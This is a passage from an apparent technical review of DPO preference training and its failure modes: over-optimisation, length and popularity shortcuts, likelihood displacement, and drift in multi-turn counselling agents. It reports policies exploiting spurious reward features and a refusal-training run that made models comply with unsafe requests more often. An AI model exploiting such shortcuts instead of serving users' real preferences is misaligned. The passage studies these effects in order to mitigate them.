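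Penalising length did not solve the problem. The team added a length penalty to the loss and retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its length-adjusted win rate improved, but quality still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the penalty may have made the fall worse. Length is therefore only one of the features that a policy can exploit.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, studied the same effect in models that recommend products. They argue that DPO gives increasing weight during training to any feature that is more common in chosen than in rejected outputs. Popularity was such a feature in their data, and after DPO the models recommended the most popular items more often and the least popular ones less often.

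Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect by automatically grouping training examples that seemed to come from similar circumstances, then penalising differences in the model's behaviour between groups. Results improved by 17% on average across four kinds of change between training and test data. A similar method might help a dialogue agent if the groups separated, for example, cooperative clients from resistant ones, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on recommendations.

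Training with a reward model can also produce these shortcuts, as it did in the agent that habitually opened with "Okay". But a developer can test a separate reward model for such biases before any policy learns from it. This isn't possible with DPO, because the implicit reward and the policy change together.

### Early stopping and softer labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality declines, though it is hard to know when to stop. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard precaution, and the early peaks in the summarisation experiments suggest that it could help.

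Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained several models with DPO for multiple epochs. Each model's win rate against its starting point rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not select the best version, and Mahadik and colleagues found the same weakness when choosing training settings. Early stopping for a dialogue agent should therefore rely on scores for complete sessions at several points in training.

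Another remedy changes the labels. Instead of treating the chosen response as certainly better, the developer can assume that each label is wrong with a probability of $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the target margin is about 2.2, and training reduces any larger margin. Softer labels therefore replace the infinite target that Azar and colleagues identified with a finite one.

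The target can still require a large change in log-probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2.2 means a difference of 22, compared with 5 under IPO. Using a single value of $\varepsilon$ also means treating an obvious preference and a close decision as equally doubtful. The softened loss still depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it does not prevent the policy from favouring replies outside it. SLiC's failure suggests that a finite stopping point alone is unlikely to prevent over-optimisation.

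### Requiring several models to agree

Barla and colleagues propose pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO) to keep the agent away from replies that the data do not clearly support. They divide the preference pairs into equal subsets and train a separate policy on each. To save memory, the policies share one language model and differ only in a small set of added parameters. When the agent replies, the probability of each candidate reply depends on the lowest probability any of the policies gives it.

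The example below uses two policies and three possible replies, and leaves out a correction for differences in scale between the policies.

| Reply | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 60% | 70% | 60% | 83% |
| Advice | 10% | 28% | 10% | 14% |
| Rambling story | 30% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The first policy has learned to tell the rambling story, perhaps because of a few odd pairs in its subset. The second has not, so the combined agent rarely tells it. If both policies had learned the habit, the combined agent would have it too. A shortcut found throughout the dataset, such as a preference for long replies, would appear in every subset, so PEPO offers little protection against it.

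The training loss is also conservative. In the theoretical version, it lowers each response's estimated win rate by adding two comparisons that the response did not win, so a response that won three of four comparisons counts as having won three of six. This resembles softening the labels, except that the adjustment shrinks as the evidence grows. In practice, Barla and colleagues used a tunable setting instead and found that its value made little difference.

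They tested PEPO on models with 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters, using a public dataset of responses from many different models. DPO's win rate rose and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off as long as it used enough policies. Two policies were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding more made the smaller models worse because each policy then trained on fewer pairs.

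The table compares PEPO with two earlier methods for preventing over-optimisation. One replaces the KL penalty with a stricter measure of change, and the other adds supervised fine-tuning to DPO. Each score is the win rate against the starting model at that method's best epoch.

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| DPO with a stricter penalty ($\chi^2$PO) | 70.7% | 82.8% |
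| DPO with supervised fine-tuning | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The proof mentioned in the paper's title is much narrower in scope than these experiments. It covers a table with a finite number of prompts and responses and a separate entry for each. The data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses. The evidence that PEPO helps language models therefore comes from the experiments, which tested single replies to instructions.

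PEPO also makes the agent slower. The exact method draws a complete reply from one policy and accepts or rejects it according to the others, so it may need many attempts when the policies disagree. The main experiments used a faster approximation, which takes the lowest probability across the policies for each token. Both versions have to run every policy for every reply in a conversation. PEPO also doesn't produce a single model that the developer can train further.

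### Preferences that no single score can represent

More data and better regularisation do not help if scores cannot describe what people prefer. Scores cannot represent circular preferences, and they can also fail when the ranking is consistent. Suppose 73% of people prefer an open question to a summary of what the client said, and 73% prefer the summary to advice. In the Bradley-Terry model, each preference corresponds to a score gap of one point, so the gap between the question and the advice must be two points. The model therefore predicts that 88% of people prefer the question to the advice. If only 73% do, no set of scores fits all three results.

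In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model the sum is always zero, but in the example it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They prove that the mismatch can leave a minimum error that a larger network does not remove.

The minimum may be small, since their upper bound on the extra loss from this source is 1/24 of the average squared sum. If that average is 1, the mismatch adds at most about 0.04 to the loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 before training. Their analysis excludes unanimous preferences, so it complements Azar and colleagues' argument but does not test it. The analysis also applies to any method that gives each response a single score, including RLHF with an ordinary reward model.

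IPO's win rate is well defined even when preferences are circular. Azar and colleagues illustrate the advantage with four responses, three of which form a cycle. They report that IPO favoured the response that beat each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favoured one that beat one of the others 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time.

This result for DPO is hard to reconcile with its loss. If every pair appears equally often and the reference model is uniform, the DPO loss is lowest when the responses rank by their average win rate. DPO should then also favour the response that beat all the others. Wills and colleagues describe a more likely source of trouble, which other researchers studied in 2026. When people want different things, pooling their votes can create a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent.

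## Why can the preferred response become less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response has gained in probability relative to the rejected one. If both become less likely but the rejected response drops more, the loss still falls, even though the agent is now less likely to give the response people preferred. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

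### A lower loss with a less likely response

Suppose again that $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response is the open question about the beers, and the rejected one is the advice. This time, training lowers both log-probabilities.

| | Open question (chosen) | Advice (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability, trained policy | −45 | −62 |
| Change | −5 | −24 |
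| Implicit reward | −0.5 | −2.4 |

The margin is 1.9 and the loss is 0.14. Judged by its loss, this policy is better than the one in the earlier worked example, which had a loss of 0.313 and made the question 20 times more probable. But this policy makes the question about 150 times less probable than it was before training.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) recorded the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, a small model trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Between the first and the thousandth epoch, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected responses from −259 to −437. Practical training runs use only a few epochs, so these numbers are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its usual size.

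The decline is harmless if the probability moves to equally good replies, such as the counselling agent asking "What do you enjoy about a beer after work?" instead of the preferred question, but harmful if it moves to something worse, such as the advice in different words. Razin and colleagues call these cases benign and catastrophic. A developer cannot tell them apart from the log-probability of the chosen response, and has to look at what the agent now says.

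### How one training step can lower both

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a small DPO step does to each response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected response's log-probability. The changes are approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

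where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the gradient weight. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is large, any parameter change that lowers the rejected response also tends to lower the chosen one. The table gives the changes in units of $C$.

| $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
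|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one in every row, but only the first row has the intended result. In the last row, the rejected response also becomes more probable, which would matter if the aim were to stop the agent from saying something dangerous. When Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise posts, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall. They report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, as in the second row.

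*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that the chosen response's probability minus the rejected one's must also rise. The paper's own update formula contradicts this, because only the ratio of the two probabilities is sure to improve. If the chosen response has a probability of 50% and the rejected one 1%, the update in the second row lowers the chosen response's probability by far more than the rejected one's.

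### Why the rejected response can dominate

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trace the imbalance to the logarithm in DPO's loss. In their illustration, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. Raising the chosen response to 100% adds only 0.9 to its log-probability, while cutting the rejected response to 0.1% subtracts 4.6 from its log-probability. Further cuts widen the margin between the two without limit.

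This argument is weaker for a full-length reply, because a log-probability of −40 can still rise a long way. The size of the gradients probably matters more. A token with a probability of 90% has a small gradient because its probability can't rise much further, while a token at 1% has a large one. The rejected response's gradient therefore tends to grow as training makes that response less likely.

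Removing the rejected responses would be a poor solution, since SDPO's gains on social tasks depended on them. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of DPO's update that makes chosen responses more likely from the part that makes rejected ones less likely. Its results suggest that the second part helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

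### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities must add up to 1, so other replies gain whatever the pair loses. An example with a single token position shows which replies gain. Suppose four tokens could come next, each with its own adjustable score, and one large training step lowers the probability of token D.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 14% |
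| C | 9% | 6% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

The step raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so A's score rises most. D loses less than one percentage point, but A gains ten, mostly from B and C. This happens only after the two responses diverge. While the preceding text is the same in both, the push towards the chosen token cancels the effect on the other tokens.

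*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds it strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that responses with low initial probability lose a disproportionate amount of it. For the counselling agent, A could be the start of its habitual advice. If a stronger model wrote an accusing reply that the agent would never give, training against that reply could instead make the habitual advice more likely.

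Jian and colleagues looked for this effect by asking a small Qwen model for the product of 11 and 12. They used five correct answers as chosen responses and five wrong ones as rejected responses, but excluded the model's most likely output from the data. DPO made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the excluded output more likely. A mistake that is already likely could therefore become more so, even when training appears to work.

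On-policy pairs should weaken the squeezing effect, because the model's own rejected responses are rarely so improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also tested a remedy that takes fewer resources, which extends the training data used before DPO to make the rejected responses more likely when DPO starts. Other responses then lost probability more slowly.

### Similar responses have similar representations

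Razin and colleagues explain displacement using the model's internal vectors. The model turns the text so far into a vector, or list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the more closely it matches the hidden embedding, the more likely the model is to predict that token next.

Suppose the model should prefer "No" to "Never". In the invented example below, the first number in each vector represents negation and the second represents emphasis. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1) because the negation that the words share cancels out.

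| Token | Vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 90% | 47% |
| Never | (1, 1) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−1, −1) | 5% | 53% |

Training has made "No" far more probable relative to "Never", but the word that gained most is "Yes".

The same thing happened in real models. Razin and colleagues used statements that a model accepts or rejects with a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO to one randomly selected statement. The table shows averages over ten such runs, including the preferred token's lowest probability during training.

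| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of "sure", and "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

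When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved harmlessly to the same word with different capitals or spacing. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to the opposite answer. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning, but it occurred here with one statement and one-token responses, and also in models that skipped the fine-tuning. IPO, which gives the margin a finite target, produced similar results.

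Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response in a single-token pair must become more likely if the hidden embeddings are frozen and only the last layer is trained. This seems to contradict these experiments, but the proof does not cover changes to the hidden embedding, which make the chosen response less likely in the example above.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

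$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, in which the probability of the chosen response falls when $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. A higher score predicts a larger fall. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in a public dataset, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, but gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

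The sums make CHES sensitive to length, because a longer rejected response contributes more terms and nearly all the terms are positive. The team therefore filtered data with a version of CHES that divides by the number of tokens.

### Refusal training that made a model refuse less

The most serious case of displacement in Razin and colleagues' paper came from safety training. They wanted two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same kind.

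After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models also refused less often on requests held out of training.

The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another is similar to training it to prefer "No" over "Never". This training moved probability away from refusals in general and towards compliance. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

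All these responses came from the models themselves. Such on-policy data may weaken the squeezing effect, but they do not prevent displacement when both samples do the same thing. This is a realistic risk for dialogue agents, because two samples from a counselling agent that usually asks questions will often both be questions.

The experiment shows that displacement can reverse the intended effect of training, but not that it usually does. The models had two and eight billion parameters, and the requests came from one benchmark. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where displacement may often be harmless.

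### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rates fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, although it raised refusals less than filtering did. Another set of pairs, with responses from many models and human labels, caused no displacement even without filtering.

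The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses refused or neither did. For a dialogue agent, a simpler check might have much of the same effect: keep only pairs whose responses take different actions, such as one that asks a question and one that gives advice. This check would not help if the aim were to train the agent to choose the better of two questions.

Filtering also discards most of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that similar pairs may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results to set the direction of the update. They report higher win rates than existing methods on several model families, and changes in log-probability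 consistent with less displacement.

### Supporting the chosen response in the loss

A supervised term adds the negative log-probability of the chosen response, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the DPO loss. The total push on the chosen response is then $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and the supervised term contributes 1. As the margin grows, DPO's part shrinks towards zero while the supervised part stays the same, so training increasingly becomes imitation of the chosen responses. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way for 100 epochs, the chosen responses approached a probability of 100% and the policy moved far from the reference model.

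DPO-Positive, which the Bielik team chose for its Polish model, acts only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. It replaces the margin with

$$m - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)$$

In the example at the start of this section, the chosen response has an implicit reward of −0.5. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty is 2.5, the margin drops from 1.9 to −0.6, and the loss rises from 0.14 to 1.04. But the policy can offset the penalty by lowering the rejected response's log-probability by another 25. Cho and colleagues make this objection, but in their own run with the Qwen model, DPO-Positive made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and kept the policy close to the reference model.

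Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the policy can lower its loss by making the rejected response less likely. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability of that response with an average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. With equal weights, this average cannot fall below half the reference probability, so most further reduction in the loss must come from making the chosen response more likely.

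The table shows scores on IFEval, a test of 541 instructions, for models trained on the same preference data.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

Each score comes from one training run, and gaps of one or two points are about as large as the sampling error on a test of this size. Plain DPO caused clear displacement in the 100-epoch run, but its scores here are close to the others. Preventing displacement may therefore help little on general instructions, even though it was essential in the refusal experiment.

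### SquaredPO

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, examine the KL penalty as a possible cause. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The response's contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest when $t$ is about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as the preferred and rejected responses, the best policy under this narrower penalty reduces both to about 37% of their reference probability or less.

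SquaredPO replaces $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where the probability has not changed. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta\left(\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right)$$

Dividing by $t$ has the same effect as increasing $\beta$ for any response that has lost probability. Pipano and colleagues argue that when a chosen response's probability is falling, this pulls it back towards its starting value.

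The formula also makes training on a pair stop early because the margin grows quickly. With $\beta$ at 0.01, as in the paper's experiments, lowering the rejected response's log-probability by 5 produces a margin of 7.4, compared with 0.05 under DPO. The formula gives little reward for raising the chosen response's probability, because the term for that response peaks when the response has become 2.7 times as probable and declines after that.

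The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those from the model before training.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO reduced displacement without eliminating it. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

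SquaredPO clearly protected the model from the damage that DPO did in later epochs. But it barely improved the summaries at any point, since its score was never far above the 50% that an unchanged model would get. The team ran SquaredPO with standard DPO settings, and it might do better with settings tuned for it. For now, the results support using SquaredPO to avoid harm from long training, but not as a stronger way to change behaviour.

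### Why correctly ordered pairs are not enough

Developers often track the share of preference pairs that a model orders correctly. A pair can count as correct if the margin is positive or if the chosen response is now more probable than the rejected one. Neither shows that the chosen response has become more probable than it was before training. In the table, the log-probabilities start at −40 for the question and −38 for the advice.

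| After training (question, advice) | Positive margin? | Question more probable than advice? | Question more probable than before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −39 | Yes | No | No |
| −45, −62 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −37, −45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wills and colleagues use the first of these measures, which they call contextual preference accuracy: how often the policy has shifted the odds towards the response that people prefer. They prove that a DPO loss close to its minimum guarantees accuracy close to the best possible, but warn that this alone does not show that the replies are better.

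In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the second measure, ranking accuracy. Most of the open models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets, even after DPO or RLHF. Adjusting for response length did not bring the scores close to what perfect training would achieve.

They also trained three models on Anthropic's dataset. In the one they present in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest. As in Yang and colleagues' argument, much of the reason is that the reference model gave the rejected response a higher probability to begin with. If the rejected response starts 40 higher in log-probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the order reverses only once the pair's loss falls below 0.02.

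Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with the win rate of the model's own replies, as judged by GPT-4. Both improved early in training. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy continued to rise but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

An agent can rank the two responses in a pair correctly and still reply badly, because it almost never gives either response. A response with a log-probability of −40 comes up about once in $10^{17}$ samples. Training may have shifted probability from both responses to the replies that the agent does give, and a correct ranking is only weak evidence that those replies are good.

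### Pairs that differ by a small edit

Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs of responses that differ by one token in the middle. Under their assumptions, a DPO step raises the probability of the chosen response's differing token, lowers the probabilities of the identical tokens after it, and leaves those of the tokens before it unchanged. The chosen response as a whole loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

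In one test, GPT-2 labelled the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When "sentiment" was added to both answers, the preferred one became less likely, and its probability fell further when the added text was "sentiment based on my judgement".

These experiments did not include counselling, so applying their results to dialogue is an inference. Suppose an expert changes "You should keep alcohol out of the house on weekdays" to "Could you keep alcohol out of the house on weekdays?" The rest of the sentence is almost the same, so DPO may make both versions less likely. The agent might then stop suggesting alcohol-free days, although the expert only wanted it to suggest them more gently.

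An edit that replaces the rest of the reply should be safer, as in the earlier example, where the two versions shared only their opening and their endings differed in wording and purpose. Edit distance did not predict displacement in ordinary preference data, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to the risk. A developer could instead calculate CHES scores for the edited pairs, or leave the shared endings out of the loss. If the chosen responses still lose probability during training, the developer could sample the agent's replies to the same histories to see whether it now asks in different words or has stopped asking.

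## Why does an agent trained on fixed conversations drift in its own?

The histories in a DPO dataset come from conversations that ended before training began. A released agent helps create its own histories, because each reply becomes part of the text it answers next. As training changes its replies, its conversations can move away from those in the data, which is called distribution drift.

The mismatch can be in the responses or in the histories. A response mismatch occurs when the dataset compares replies that the current agent would hardly ever give, which often happens when another author wrote the chosen ones. A history mismatch occurs when the agent reaches points in a conversation that are unlike any in the data. Sampling new replies from the agent removes the response mismatch, but the history mismatch remains if those replies answer old histories.

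### How a changed first reply alters the fifth turn

Suppose the counselling histories come from an earlier version of the agent, which usually gave advice straight away. When it told clients to keep alcohol out of the house, many of them argued. By the agent's fifth turn, a typical history contains four pieces of advice and a client explaining why none of them will work. At each of the agent's turns in these histories, DPO teaches the agent to prefer an open question.

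The trained agent opens with a question, so the client describes a stressful job instead of defending the beers. The agent asks about the job, and the client mentions an argument at home. Two questions later, the client is thinking about cutting down and asks, "So what should I do?" No conversation history in the training data looks like this. The agent has learned that a question is better than advice when a client is arguing, and it may well ask a fifth question. Held-out pairs would not reveal the fault, because they come from the same fixed conversations.

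The toy counselling agent shows how fast the histories can change. It asked a question in 20% of its turns before training and 65% afterwards. If these rates are the same at every turn, the old agent asks four questions in a row in 0.16% of conversations and the trained agent does so in 18%, about 112 times as often.

In general, the probability of reaching a history $x_h$ changes by a factor that depends on all the agent's earlier responses:

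$$\frac{P(x_h \mid \pi_\theta)}{P(x_h \mid \pi_{\text{ref}})} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h-1} \delta_t\right)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is again the change in the log-probability of the agent's $t$-th response. The terms for the user's replies cancel, as they do in the losses for whole sessions. Small changes at each turn therefore multiply over a conversation.

Shani and colleagues prove a matching result for KL divergence. The divergence between two policies over whole conversations is the sum of their divergences at each turn, averaged over the histories the trained policy reaches. In the toy example, a divergence of 0.48 per turn adds up to 2.4 over five turns. DPO cannot measure this total because its loss covers only the histories in the dataset.

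### Training on the agent's own histories

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, tested the two mismatches separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. A reward model scored the conversations for training. GPT-4 then compared the trained agent with the original model at every turn, using 500 test prompts.

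The table gives the win rates for three versions of DPO, all of which trained only the last response in each conversation.

| Training data | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old histories, old responses | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| Old histories, agent's responses | 56.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| Agent's histories, agent's responses | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% |

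Replacing the old responses raised the average win rate by 5.9 points, and replacing the histories as well added another 2.0. The response mismatch therefore reduced the win rate more overall. But the benefit of using the agent's own histories grew from 0.6 points at the first turn to 3.6 at the fifth, as one would expect if drift builds up during a conversation.

Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so these gaps alone could be due to chance. But Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other training algorithms, RLOO and REBEL. Training on the agent's own histories was ahead at turns four and five for all three algorithms, by 3.4 to 9.4 points. It was behind for two of the three at the first turn, before drift begins. This is fairly good evidence that history mismatch harms later turns.

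Gao and colleagues' results do not quite support their stronger claim that training on the agent's own histories consistently beats training on old ones. They also tested a version that kept the old histories but trained responses at randomly chosen turns, judging each by how the conversation ended. It averaged 52.7% with DPO, compared with 53.7% for training the last response on the agent's own histories. With REBEL the two were level, and with RLOO the version with old histories was ahead, 50.2% to 48.0%. Training on every part of the conversation may matter as much as where the histories come from.

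Their own method, REFUEL, does both:

1. The current agent holds a conversation with the simulated user.
2. The software goes back to a randomly chosen turn. The agent writes a second response to the same history, and the conversation continues to its end.
3. The reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. Training adjusts the agent to fit the difference between the two scores.
5. The updated agent generates the conversations for the next round.

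With scores $R$ and $R'$ for the two conversations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFUEL}} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\big(\delta - \delta'\big) - \big(R - R'\big)\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities since the start of the round, and $1/\eta$ plays the part of $\beta$. A squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average of its targets. Lucky and unlucky user replies therefore tend to cancel over many similar conversations, whereas M-DPO attributes the luck to the agent. The price is a separate reward model.

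After two rounds of training, REFUEL's win rate was 55.2% at the first turn and 58.6% at the fifth. It overtook the untrained 70-billion-parameter model at turns four and five, but the larger model was far ahead at the first turn (70.4%) and still ahead on average. Most of the benefit came from the first round, since the second raised the average only from 56.3% to 56.6%. Training and testing used the same simulated user, so the agent may have adapted to that particular user.

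Gao and colleagues also ran a test in which the user's questions came from recorded dialogues. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues and 79.6% on a reasoning dataset, against 80.2% and 73.4% for the best alternative. The questions did not change in response to the agent, so the test measures only the drift caused by the agent's own earlier replies.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

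Coverage means how well the data span the responses that a policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it for data written by the reference model with the largest ratio

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If a policy gives some reply 100 times as often as the reference model does, a mistake about that reply can matter 100 times as much in use as it did in training.

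Their guarantees for DPO and RLHF have the same form. Each method falls short of the best policy by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data. For DPO, $C$ has to cover every possible policy, which is called global coverage. For RLHF, it has to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. RLHF samples from the current policy and penalises divergence from the reference model on those samples, which keeps the policy within that limit as long as the reward model's scores are bounded.

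Without global coverage, a reply such as the rambling story about beer can gain probability with no increase in the DPO loss. Suppose that the reference model gives only the open question or the advice, that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that DPO sets both implicit rewards 0.01 too low. Each of these two replies then loses about 9.5% of its probability, all of which goes to the story. Under RLHF, the KL penalty on the story would be infinite, because the reference model never gives it.

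Real language models give every reply some probability, so the penalty is never infinite, but the ratio could still reach about $10^{17}$ for a reply with a reference log-probability of −40. A guarantee multiplied by such a number is very weak. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can also be large near the reference model. Their theorem gives a reason to expect sampling from the current policy to help, but not an estimate of how much.

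That analysis concerns single responses. In a conversation, the training data must also cover the histories, so Gao and colleagues' guarantee for REFUEL multiplies a ratio for responses by a ratio for histories. The toy agent's factor of 112 is a ratio for histories. Under the guarantee, REFUEL can match only policies that its training conversations cover. If the agent never suggests a drink-free day, it cannot learn from its own conversations that the suggestion works.

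Song and colleagues also propose a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on new replies from the current policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The new replies need no preference labels. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO, compared with 44.4% with DPO, and its divergence was 49 rather than 69.

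The team also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on MT-Bench, whose questions have two turns. DPO lowered the score from 8.31 to 8.08 out of 10 on the first turn and from 7.89 to 7.41 on the second. HyPO scored 8.43 and 7.75. The larger loss on the second turn is consistent with drift, but two turns on a small benchmark are weak evidence. HyPO still takes its conversation histories from the dataset, so it restrains the agent's replies without exposing it to new situations.

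### Tasks outside conversation

Two studies of agents that act over many steps also found weaknesses in DPO. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* (2025) compared DPO with other methods on a grid navigation task and a shared-control racing task. DPO and a related method, contrastive preference optimisation, could make the agent worse when the rejected examples were not valid negatives. Both also struggled to recover the variety of strategies in the original model.

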